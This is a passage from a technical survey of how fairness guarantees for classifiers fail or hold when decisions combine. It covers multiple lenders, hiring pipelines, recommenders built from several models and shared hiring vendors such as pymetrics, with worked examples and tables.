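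Dwork and Ilvento prove that two offices can each use an individually fair classifier and still violate AND fairness together. This is always possible when two people differ under both offices' metrics and the outcome metric puts them no further apart than either office does. For example, if the two people are 0.5 apart under all three metrics, each office may accept one of them for certain and the other with a chance of 0.5. Their chances of getting both acceptances are then 1 and 0.25, a gap of 0.75, which exceeds the 0.5 that the outcome metric allows.

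With two identical decisions, the gap in the chance of passing both is (p_u − p_v) × (p_u + p_v), which is wider than the gap for one decision when the chances add up to more than 1. High acceptance rates therefore keep the gap from widening for people who need one acceptance, but not for people who need two. Students face both problems because they need at least one college that offers both a place and enough money. When decisions are made in stages, as when the aid office considers only admitted students, the later stage also compares a different group of people.

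### Equal averages that come apart

Group fairness rules have a similar weakness. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a classifier accepts each member of the first group with probability 0.75. In the second group, it accepts everyone in the stronger half and each member of the weaker half with probability 0.5. Both groups have an average acceptance probability of 0.75, so a single firm satisfies parity. After two applications, the average probability of at least one acceptance is 0.9375 in the first group and 0.875 in the second.

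The difference comes from the variation within the mixed group. The share of a group that two identical firms both refuse equals the square of the average chance of refusal plus the variance of that chance across the group's members. The average chance is 0.25 in both groups, which gives a square of 0.0625. The variance is 0 in the uniform group and 0.0625 in the mixed group, so twice as many people in the mixed group are refused by both firms.

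Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as something of a technicality, because the second application has brought every individual's chances closer together. A classifier could avoid it by treating everyone in the example equally, but that would mean discarding useful information about who is stronger. This is a good defence of the firm's treatment of individuals, but it is less reassuring about the groups, since 12.5% of one and 6.25% of the other receive no acceptance even though each firm's own figures show perfect parity.

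### Bounding ratios instead of differences

One response is to change how individual fairness measures a difference in treatment. When acceptance is rare, two applicants' chances can differ greatly in relative terms but only slightly in absolute terms. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, imagines many universities that each give one applicant no chance and a similar applicant a tiny one. If the tiny chance is 2%, the difference at each university is only 0.02, but after 100 applications the second applicant has an 87% chance of a place somewhere and the first still has none.

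Mossé's alternative builds on the ratio measure that Dwork and colleagues introduced. It requires, for every two people u and v:

Pr(u is accepted) ≤ Pr(v is accepted) × e^d(u, v)

Two applicants at distance 0 must have equal chances. At distance 0.69, one applicant's chance may be up to twice the other's, whether the chances are 40% and 20% or 0.2% and 0.1%. If one applicant has a positive chance, every applicant at a finite distance from them must have one too.

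Mossé proves how this rule behaves when independent firms' decisions combine. If a person needs at least one acceptance, the combined system satisfies the rule under a metric that assigns each pair of people the largest distance any firm's metric gives them. If a person needs every acceptance, the metric instead assigns each pair the sum of the firms' distances.

The result for AND follows from multiplying the firms' inequalities. If admissions and financial aid each give one student at most 1.5 times another's chance, the student's chance of getting both is at most 2.25 times the other's. For OR, let r be the largest ratio at any firm. With two firms, the chance of at least one acceptance is the sum of the two chances minus the chance that both accept. Multiplying both chances by r multiplies the sum by r but the amount subtracted by r², so the result grows by a factor of at most r.

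For the students with chances of 0.1 and 0.2, the ratio is 2 after one application, about 1.6 after six and about 1.1 after twenty. So if the colleges decide independently, a regulator who checks ratios at each college has a guarantee for the whole market. The original rule offers no such guarantee. Dwork and Ilvento observe that fairness under the original rule can improve or worsen irregularly as decisions accumulate, whereas privacy losses under differential privacy build up predictably.

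The ratio rule achieves this partly by ignoring refusals. The weaker student's chance of getting nothing is 1.1 times the stronger student's after one application, twice as large after six, and more than ten times as large after twenty. Dwork and colleagues applied the ratio to every outcome, including refusal. Mossé treats acceptance and refusal separately because a limit on refusal ratios at each firm doesn't carry over to the combined outcome in the same way. The rule also leaves the absolute gap of 0.27 between the students' chances after six applications. It is most useful where acceptance is rare and the main worry is that someone has no chance at all, and less useful where ending up with nothing is a disaster.

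Mossé also proposes a group rule based on the geometric mean, which multiplies the members' chances together and takes the appropriate root. A high chance for one member offsets another's low chance less than it would in an ordinary average. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, the geometric mean is 0.75 in the uniform group and 0.71 in the mixed one, so this measure would reveal a difference at a single firm. One weakness is that a single member with no chance brings the group's figure to zero.

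### Equal opportunity under competition

All of these results assume that firms decide independently. Real lenders read many of the same files, and an applicant refused by one lender is often more likely to be refused by the next. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) study what happens when the strength of this correlation differs between groups. They examine ecosystem fairness, meaning fairness in people's outcomes after all the firms in a market have decided.

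In their model, a deserving borrower is one who would repay, and a lender's miss rate β is the share of deserving borrowers it makes no offer to. A lender satisfies equal opportunity if its miss rate is the same in both groups. The market satisfies equal opportunity under competition if deserving borrowers in both groups have the same chance of getting at least one offer.

To find the market's gap, let M₁ be 1 if the first lender misses a given deserving borrower and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for the second lender. The borrower gets no offer only if both are 1. In group g, the chance of this is:

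Pr(M₁ = 1 and M₂ = 1) = β₁β₂ + ρ_g σ₁σ₂

Here ρ_g is the correlation between the two lenders' misses in that group, and σ is the standard deviation of a lender's misses, which equals √(β(1 − β)). Equal opportunity makes β₁ and β₂ the same in both groups, so σ₁ and σ₂ are the same too. Subtracting one group's chance from the other's leaves:

gap = σ₁σ₂ × |ρ_A − ρ_B|

Suppose each of two lenders misses 10% of deserving borrowers in each group, so σ₁σ₂ = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the lenders' misses are independent in group A, only 1% of its deserving borrowers get no offer. If the lenders miss exactly the same people in group B, 10% get no offer. The market then has a gap of 9 percentage points between the groups, although neither lender has a gap on its own. The gap is largest, at 10 points, when the lenders never miss the same person in A but still miss exactly the same people in B.

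The formula also explains Dwork and Ilvento's example of equal averages. In the mixed group, a refused applicant is more likely to belong to the weaker half, and so to be refused again. The correlation is therefore one third, compared with zero in the uniform group, and the formula gives the same gap of 0.0625.

Gradwohl and colleagues report that their findings also hold for equalized odds and demographic parity. For demographic parity, the calculation counts refusals among everyone in a group instead of misses among the deserving. Suppose two lenders each approve 40% of both groups. If they approve the same people in one group and decide independently in the other, 40% of the first group and 64% of the second get at least one offer. This 24-point gap is nearly as large as the 30-point gap that a single lender with no fairness rule produced in the lending example.

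More lenders can widen the gap. If n lenders each have a miss rate of β, and they all miss the same people in one group but miss people independently in the other, the gap is β − βⁿ. With a 50% miss rate, it rises from 25 points with two lenders to 47 with five. The extra lenders don't hurt anyone, but they help only the group with independent misses, since borrowers in the other group gain nothing from applying again. A vendor that supplies several lenders with the same model could produce correlations this high.

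The result also depends on what a second offer is worth. Gradwohl and colleagues give a borrower a value of 1 for one offer and k for two, and find that the gap in average value is |k − 2| times the original gap. If a second offer adds 0.2, perhaps because the borrower can use it to negotiate, the 9-point gap shrinks to 7.2. At k = 2 the gap disappears, because the second offer is worth as much as the first. Above 2, the advantage switches to the group with the higher correlation, whose members more often get both offers or neither. k could be above 2 for someone who needs two loans to complete one purchase.

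### Lenders that serve different people

A gap can also arise when misses are uncorrelated but the lenders' customers overlap more in one group than in the other. Let γ be the share of a group that both lenders consider, and suppose one lender or the other considers everyone else. With the same miss rate β at both lenders, a deserving borrower whom both consider has a β² chance of no offer, and one whom a single lender considers has a β chance. The group's average is therefore β − γβ(1 − β), and the difference between the groups is:

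gap = β(1 − β) × |γ_A − γ_B|

If each lender misses 10% of deserving borrowers, and the overlap is 80% in A and 30% in B, then 2.8% of deserving borrowers in A and 7.3% in B get no offer. The overlap might differ because one lender has few branches or little advertising in the areas where B's members live. Neither lender would find anything wrong in its own approval records.

### Correcting each lender can make the market worse

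Regulators usually ask firms to correct their own classifiers, but making each lender fairer can make the market as a whole less fair. Gradwohl and colleagues construct cases in which the market has no gap before the lenders adopt equal opportunity and has one afterwards.

For example, suppose two lenders each miss 10% of deserving borrowers in group A and 20% in group B. In A, they miss the same people, so 10% get no offer. In B, each lender makes offers to half of the people the other misses, so 10% also get no offer. Each lender violates equal opportunity, but across the market, deserving borrowers in both groups are equally likely to get an offer.

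Each lender then corrects itself by approving, at random, half of the applicants in B whom its model refuses. This lowers its miss rate in B to 10%, the same as in A. But a deserving borrower whom both models refuse now has two independent chances of being approved, and only one in four such borrowers is turned down both times. As a result, 2.5% of deserving borrowers in B get no offer, compared with 10% in A.

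A regulator might welcome this correction anyway, because no deserving borrower has lost an offer. The lenders could instead have raised their miss rates in A to 20% by randomly refusing one in nine of the deserving borrowers they used to approve. Then 11.1% of deserving borrowers in A would get no offer, compared with 10% in B. The market would be slightly less fair than before, and nobody would benefit.

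In experiments, Gradwohl and colleagues found that adjusting each classifier to satisfy equal opportunity often widened the market's gap. When the gap widened, it often grew by a large factor, though it can still be small if it started close to zero. This is a reason to check the combined result after a correction, but not to stop correcting individual lenders, since a market of uncorrected lenders can be unfair too.

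The model leaves out interest rates, so two groups could have the same chance of an offer while one of them pays far more. Gradwohl and colleagues recommend that auditors and regulators account for correlation and overlap, and that fairness adjustments be designed for the lenders jointly. This would be difficult in practice because lenders don't normally know whom their rivals have refused.

### When more lenders help

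An earlier simulation reached a more favourable conclusion about competition. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) modelled 1,000 people, half of them in a protected group that was less likely to repay on average. In each of 50 rounds, 100 people applied for loans. Repaying raised a borrower's later chance of repaying by 5 percentage points, and defaulting lowered it by the same amount. Lenders used the same threshold for both groups but estimated repayment with some error. With two lenders, the gap between the groups' true positive rates was smaller than with either lender alone.

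The two findings are compatible because they start with different lenders. Ray and colleagues started with lenders that each had a gap, and a second lender, especially a more lenient one, gave good borrowers in the protected group another chance. Gradwohl and colleagues started with lenders that had no gap, so competition could only create a gap or leave the market without one. To judge whether a new lender will help, a regulator therefore needs to know how unequal the existing lenders are and how often they refuse the same people.

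In a larger version with 20 lenders and 100,000 people, Ray and colleagues found high true positive rates and small gaps when everyone applied to every lender, because almost everyone found one that approved them. When members of the protected group applied to only three lenders chosen at random, their approval rate fell and the gap widened. The loss was smaller when the three came from the more lenient half of the market. Ray and colleagues suggest that policymakers remove the costs of applying, which would also address the unequal numbers of applications that worried Dwork and Ilvento.

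*Fairness under Competition* has a close parallel in research on college admissions. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) considers colleges whose rankings each represent every group at every level in proportion to its share of applicants. If the colleges agree more about one group than another, the group they agree about less still does better, other things being equal. Standardised tests make colleges' assessments more alike, so if more members of one group take the tests, that is enough to make colleges agree more about that group.

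## When decisions follow one another in stages

An employer may screen résumés, interview the people who pass, and later promote one of those it hires. Researchers call such a sequence a pipeline. Each later stage compares only the people who remain, so a person's result can depend on who else got through. This differs from a series of independent decisions, such as applications to several colleges. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) shows that two stages can each be individually fair and together still give similar people arbitrarily different results.

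### Fair hiring followed by unfair promotion

In the paper's main example, a company hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Hiring is individually fair, and so is promotion among people on the same team, but nothing limits how differently people on different teams are treated.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev are equally qualified. The company tosses a coin to hire either Ana and Ben or Cara and Dev, so each has a 50% chance of a job. It later promotes both hires if they are Ana and Ben, and neither if they are Cara and Dev. Teammates always get the same result, so the promotion rule is fair within each team. Yet the distance between Ana and Cara is 0, while their chances of promotion if hired differ by 1, the largest possible difference.

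That rule is arbitrary, but a sensible rule can cause the same problem. Dwork and colleagues compare two possible teams of five. The company promotes one person per team on average and gives the best performers the highest chance that fairness within the team allows.

| Team 1 | Qualification | Chance of promotion | Team 2 | Qualification | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 35% | Frank | 0.8 | 57% |
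| Eve | 0.8 | 35% | George | 0.6 | 36% |
| Bob | 0.7 | 25% | Julia | 0.3 | 7% |
| Charlie | 0.5 | 5% | Ivan | 0.2 | 0% |
| Dan | 0.2 | 0% | Harriet | 0.1 | 0% |

Alice and Frank are equally qualified, but Alice has to compete with Eve and Bob, while Frank's nearest rival is much less qualified. George has a better chance than Bob, even though Bob is more qualified.

A well-meaning company can create such teams. If it has struggled to keep minority employees, it might hire its most talented minority candidates together, for mutual support, and spread talented majority candidates across other teams. The minority employees then compete with one another for promotion, while each talented majority employee stands out. Splitting up the talented minority employees can also hurt them. If the company pays everyone on a team the same bonus, based on the team's average performance, a talented person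 on a weak team earns less. A malicious company could pair almost every minority employee with a more qualified majority colleague, and an auditor who compared only the average quality of teams would find nothing wrong.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count people who never got the job. Suppose two candidates are 0.1 apart and each has a 10% chance of being hired. Once hired, one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Their overall chances of promotion are 9% and 1%, a difference of 0.08, so the pipeline passes. If the auditor compares only people who were hired, the difference is 0.8 and the pipeline fails. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the comparison among employees matters more when promotion comes long after hiring, and that the overall comparison may suit stages that follow closely, such as résumé screening and interviews.

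### Conditions on the first stage

A company could avoid these problems by designing all the stages together, but that would fix its pay and promotion rules in advance, and a later manager may not know how the earlier screening worked. Dwork and colleagues instead design the first stage to stay fair under every later rule in an agreed family. Their condition is that similar people must have similar chances of joining each type of team. Teams belong to the same type if every permitted later rule would treat those people similarly in them. For some broad families of rules, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

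What it demands depends on how later rules treat teammates:

- **Later rules ignore teammates.** Any individually fair first stage is enough.
- **Swapping one member for a similar person changes little.** The first stage should be monotonic. If one candidate has a higher overall chance of selection than another, then any given set of teammates must be at least as likely to get the first candidate as the second. This protects overall chances, but not always the chances among people who get the job.
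- **Later rules look only at how many people of each quality level a team contains.** The company can fix those numbers and use any individually fair method to choose people within each level. The shares it takes from different levels must not differ too much, given the distances between them.

If the company were equally likely to hire each of the two teams above with Alice and Frank swapped, then under the same promotion rule they would each have an average promotion chance of 46%.

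To keep chances fair among people who get the job, Dwork and colleagues propose a method that gives each candidate an individually fair probability of passing, then randomly decides who passes using those probabilities. If at least k people pass, the company picks k of them at random. Otherwise, it repeats the process. Waiting until exactly k people pass would be unfair. Suppose a company needs three people, and two candidates have a probability of 1 while ten have 0.9. Exactly three people pass only when exactly one of the ten does, so each of the ten would have a 10% chance of a job, while the other two would be certain to get one.

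These guarantees don't cover a manager who changes the rule after seeing the team, for example by switching to equal bonuses so that a disliked employee doesn't get the largest one. They also rely on a single similarity metric for both stages, although the best programmer on a team may not be the best person to manage it.

### Choosing a fixed number of people

A company with a fixed number of places can't decide about each candidate independently, because every acceptance leaves fewer places for the rest. Dwork and Ilvento call this problem cohort selection. Suppose four equally qualified people apply for one job, and a fair classifier accepts each with probability 0.5. If the company considers them in order, stops at the first acceptance, and gives the last person the job if nobody else gets it, their chances are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. People with friends at the company may hear about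 the job first, so the order can favour them even though the classifier is fair.

Dwork and Ilvento's method PermuteThenClassify removes this advantage:

1. Put everyone in a random order.
2. Apply the fair classifier to each person in turn and select those it accepts.
3. Stop when all the places are full.
4. If the number of people left ever equals the number of places left, select everyone who remains.

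Each of the four applicants then has a 25% chance. To prove that the method is individually fair in general, Dwork and Ilvento match each order with the order in which two people, u and v, swap places. They compare u's chance in one order with v's chance in the other, and show that the difference never exceeds the difference between the classifier's probabilities for them. Every order is equally likely, so the limit also holds for their chances averaged over all orders.

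The method works poorly if the classifier is too strict for the number of places. With 100 candidates, 50 places and a classifier that accepts 5% of people, the last step fills about 47 places without regard to qualifications.

Dwork and Ilvento propose WeightedSampling as an alternative. It gives every possible group of the right size a weight equal to the sum of its members' acceptance probabilities, and draws one group with probability proportional to its weight. This is individually fair if the classifier would accept at least one person in the pool on average. WeightedSampling is equivalent to drawing one person in proportion to the acceptance probabilities and filling every other place at random, so only one place depends on the classifier. Dwork and Ilvento's expectation that it will choose stronger groups than PermuteThenClassify therefore seems doubtful. In the example with 50 places,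 a candidate whose acceptance probability is 10 percentage points higher than another's gains about 5 points under PermuteThenClassify and only about 1 under WeightedSampling.

Some employers must decide about each applicant before seeing the next. If applicants arrive in random order and the employer knows how many will come, PermuteThenClassify still works without its shuffling step. If someone can manipulate the order but the total is known, the employer can choose the winning positions at random in advance, which is fair but no better than a lottery.

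No fair hiring method exists if someone can manipulate the order of applicants and the employer doesn't know how many there will be. Suppose the employer must hire exactly two people. Because only two might apply, it has to accept the first two. A third applicant would then have no chance, even if they were nearly identical to one of the first two. Dwork and Ilvento warn that letting the employer occasionally leave places empty doesn't easily solve the problem when there are many possible pool sizes.

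### Equal opportunity from stage to stage

Group fairness can hold across a whole pipeline if it holds at each stage among the qualified people who reach that stage. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) studies an employer who chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. A qualified person's chance of a job is the chance of an interview multiplied by the chance of an offer after one. If qualified people in both groups have equal chances at each step, their overall chances are equal too.

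Deliberate preferences multiply across stages in the same way. In an example from Bower and colleagues, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and then 2 jobs, and the same share of each group is qualified. With no preference, minority applicants get 0.2 jobs on average. Tripling their relative chance at either stage alone raises the average to 0.5 jobs.

| Where the employer gives a preference | Minority interviews | Minority hires |
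|---|---|---|
| Interview stage only | 5 | 0.5 |
| Hiring stage only | 2 | 0.5 |
| Interview stage, then reversed at the hiring stage | 5 | 0.2 |

An employer may find a preference at the interview stage easier to defend in public, and the expected result is the same. But a later stage can't always correct an earlier one. If only one minority applicant reaches the interview, the employer can hire at most one.

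The interview stage must give people who can do the job the same chance of an interview in either group, and equal chances for people with good résumés don't guarantee this. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but 80 of those in group A and only 40 of those in group B have good résumés, perhaps because fewer people in B had help writing one. The employer interviews everyone with a good résumé and then hires half of the capable people it meets from each group. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard, yet 40% of capable people in A get a job and only 20% in B.

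Tests can also be less reliable for one group. Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, prove that when test noise differs between groups, an employer can't combine the same number of tests for everyone, the same decision rule and the same outcomes in both groups.

### Keeping screening efficient

An employer with several cheap tests and an expensive final interview has a financial reason to treat groups differently. In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) look for the most efficient way to give qualified people in every group the same chance of reaching the interview. The employer can't change the tests, but it can choose what share of those who pass or fail each test move on. Blum and colleagues measure efficiency by precision, the share of interviewed people who are qualified, and recall,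 the share of qualified people who reach the interview.

In one of their examples, every qualified person in group A passes a test, but only 80% of those in group B do. Half of the unqualified people in each group also pass. If half of each equally large group is qualified, the employer's options include:

| Who gets an interview | Recall in A | Recall in B | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people in A who pass | 100% | 0% | 67% |
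| 80% of those who pass in A, all who pass in B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| All who pass in A, everyone in B | 100% | 100% | 57% |

An employer that cared only about precision would interview nobody from B, because people who pass in A are slightly more likely to be qualified. The 80% option satisfies equal opportunity but lowers precision by about three percentage points.

Blum and colleagues prove that their opportunity ratio policy gives the highest precision that equal opportunity allows, for any number of tests. The employer finds the group whose qualified members are least likely to pass every test, and advances everyone in it who passes. In each other group, it randomly holds back enough of those who pass the first test that qualified people in every group have the same chance of getting through all the stages. Nobody who fails a test moves on.

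A regulator might instead require equal opportunity after every test. That doesn't reduce the best possible precision, because randomly holding people back removes the same share of qualified and unqualified people. But it can reduce recall. Suppose qualified people in A pass the first test 75% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and the rates are reversed in B. In each group, 37.5% of qualified people pass both tests, so the process as a whole needs no correction. Equalising each stage would cut the higher pass rate to 50% at both tests, and only 25% of qualified people would reach the interview. The employer would then need one and a half times as many applicants to fill the same jobs.

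When an employer values both precision and recall, the best policy may skip some tests for some groups. In the same example, the first test works better for group A and the second for group B. Suppose nobody unqualified passes the better test for their group. Using only that test for each group then gives perfect precision and doubles recall to 75%. Blum and colleagues give an exact algorithm for finding the best policy, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of stages and groups. They also give a faster algorithm that finds a policy close to the best.

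These policies depend on knowing each applicant's group. A policy that ignores group membership can be much less efficient, and in some cases the only fair policy of this kind uses no tests at all. The employer must also know how often qualified and unqualified people in each group pass each test, which is hard to learn about people it never interviews.

### A manager's choice from an algorithm's shortlist

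A human manager often makes the final hiring decision. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) ask whether a shortlist with equal numbers of men and women leads the manager to choose more women. Firms often apply such rules to shortlists because US law bars hiring quotas. An equal-numbers rule goes further than demographic parity, which would match women's share of the shortlist to their share of applicants.

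Parasurama and Ipeirotis find that the effect of balancing a shortlist by gender depends on how closely the manager agrees with the algorithm. When fewer women apply, the algorithm has to lower its cutoff for women to balance the shortlist. A manager who ranks people exactly as the algorithm does will put the extra women near the bottom, so balancing the shortlist won't change who is chosen. If the manager's judgments are unrelated to the algorithm's, half of those chosen will be women. Neither result requires the manager to be biased.

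The estimate of agreement between the two stages comes from records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. One model used résumés and job descriptions to predict who passed the initial screening, and another used them to predict whom managers advanced after the first interview. The average correlation between the two models' scores was 0.43.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis then simulated the effect of balanced shortlists for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the people the manager advanced. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%. Balanced shortlists helped, but the manager's choices removed about half of the gain. These results were simulated on the assumption that managers are unbiased, so real results could be worse.

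They propose a shortlist that complements the manager's judgment. It selects strong candidates the manager might otherwise overlook, and chooses men and women the manager is likely to rate similarly. In their simulations, this increased women's share of hires substantially with little loss of quality. An algorithm that copies the manager also adds little information about who will do the job well, so if two algorithms are equally accurate, the one that differs more from the manager is more useful as well as better for diversity.

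### Recommenders built from several models

Fair parts can also produce an unfair whole when several models contribute to one ranking. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, a study from Google, describe a book recommender that multiplies the predicted chance of a click by the predicted rating after a click. They consider four books:

| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
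|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each group has one book in the top two when the books are ranked by either prediction alone, but the two white authors' books take both places when the ranking uses the product. The two predictions for each book add up to 0.5, but multiplying them favours books with two middling numbers over books with one high and one low.

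Wang and colleagues tested how often this happens in a large recommender system in real use, with one model for clicks and two for user satisfaction. They compared pairs of items from two groups, where a user had clicked on only one item in each pair, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 59% of the time when the clicked item came from one group and 74% when it came from the other.

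They first simulated a correction by adjusting the models' scores to have the same distribution in each group. Correcting one model left a gap of 7 to 13 points, while correcting all three left about 2 points. They then retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness. Retraining one left a gap of 7 to 9 points, while retraining all three independently left 1.3 points.

This is good evidence that separate teams can sometimes make a system fair by each correcting its own model. It worked here partly because most of the models' scores were correlated. In artificial data where the two scores were independent, correcting both reduced the gap in how prominently the groups appeared from 0.53 to about 0.04, on a scale where 1 means one group gets all the exposure. When high scores from one model tended to accompany low scores from the other within one group, as with the non-white authors' books,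 the same correction left a gap of 0.25. A company can run such a simulation cheaply to learn which case it faces before it retrains any models.

### Stacking corrections in one system

A developer can also apply several bias corrections to a single model, adjusting the data, the training and the final predictions. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai et al., 2022) tests nine corrections, two for data, four for training and three for predictions. It covers each one alone, all 50 ways of combining corrections from different stages, and no correction. The tests use four datasets, including the Adult census data and COMPAS, with nine measures of fairness and two of predictive performance.

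On average, combinations of corrections were fairer than single corrections but predicted less well. However, adding a correction did not always improve fairness or reduce performance. The chance of both high fairness and a high F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose with the number of corrections. Developers therefore have reason to test combinations, but not to assume that more corrections are better.

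Ghai also reports that the corrections tended to cause more wrongly unfavourable decisions for the privileged group and more wrongly favourable ones for the unprivileged group. The measured gap between groups can shrink while these errors increase, so Ghai recommends measuring the effect on each group as well as the difference between them.

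## When many firms use the same vendor's algorithm

An employer can redesign the stages of its own hiring process, but it has little control over how much its decisions overlap with other employers'. The overlap can be large when many employers buy screening software from the same vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, report that by May 2023 over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

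An algorithmic monoculture is a market in which many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can wipe out the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. In a polyculture, firms judge applicants independently. Critics of monoculture worry that firms will make worse choices and that every firm will reject the same applicants.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

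*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of hires even when it is more accurate than any firm's own staff. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest person on its ranking who is still available. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, with mistakes independent of the other firm's, or it can buy the vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every buyer.

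Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model of ranking errors, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Suppose this factor is 0.5 for the staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The staff then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

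| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both relied on their staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network can slow down all the traffic.

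The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, and any mistake in the ranking affects both hires. With a separate ranking, the second firm would assess the remaining candidates independently.

The general proof relies on two conditions. The firm choosing second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate shared one. It must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a weaker rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the staff and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own staff. At some higher level of accuracy, that firm does equally well with either, but worse than if both firms used staff. If the algorithm improves slightly more,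 both firms will strictly prefer it and still be worse off than before it existed.

The known losses are mostly small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, the value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible if some hires cost a firm more than they produce. Under Plackett–Luce, a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and a much more accurate algorithm makes both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a hiring market of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. "Welfare" here means the total value of the people hired, so these results don't measure what happens to the people who are turned away.

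### Measuring rejection by everyone

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of what happens to those people. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision maker they deal with. To measure it, they compare systemic rejection, meaning refusal by every firm, with the rate that independent decisions would produce:

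homogenization = (share of people whom every firm refuses) / (product of the firms' refusal rates)

If two lenders each refuse 40% of applicants and decide independently, 16% of applicants will be refused by both. If 24% are in fact refused by both, the ratio of the actual share to the expected share is 1.5. If the lenders use the same algorithm with the same cutoff, both refuse the same 40%, and the ratio is 2.5. The ratio measures overlap, not the number of people affected, so two lenders that refuse the same 5% of applicants have a ratio of 20, although far fewer people go without a loan.

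A group version of this ratio replaces each person's outcomes with the refusal rates of that person's group. Suppose two lenders both use the scores and cutoff from the lending example. Each refuses the same 90 of 200 applicants, or 45%, so the individual ratio is 0.45/0.2025, or about 2.2. The refusal rate is 30% for group A and 60% for group B, so the group ratio is only about 1.1. Most of the overlap therefore concerns particular people within each group, and a comparison of groups would miss it.

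The 2022 experiments found a similar pattern. Sharing training data among models reliably increased homogenization on three datasets used in fairness research, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. Training only a simple final layer on top of one led to more homogeneous outcomes than adjusting the whole model.

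*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial and other deployed systems and found homogeneous outcomes in several settings. Improving the models mostly did not reduce them. In skin diagnosis, the cases that human dermatologists got wrong partly predicted the cases on which the models failed together, so some of the overlap comes from cases that are hard for everyone.

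### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study was the first to follow real applicants across many employers that used the same hiring vendor. The vendor, pymetrics, gave the researchers data on 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics could not veto the findings.

Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications don't get a recommendation. The study counts these as rejections, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average and recruiters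 are unlikely to look at the ones without a recommendation.

The researchers first looked for racial gaps. Under US guidelines, a position shows adverse impact against a group if the group's selection rate fails the four-fifths rule and the gap is statistically significant. When pymetrics researchers pooled all applications, they found no gap that large. The new study confirmed this, then tested each position separately.

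| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

When positions are pooled, the lowest group's recommendation rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. Yet about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If those positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling with the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. The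 vendor could recommend men and women at equal rates overall even though it discriminates in every job.

The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model and the games do not openly reveal anyone's race. The figures in the table are conservative because the researchers corrected for the number of positions they tested. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants.

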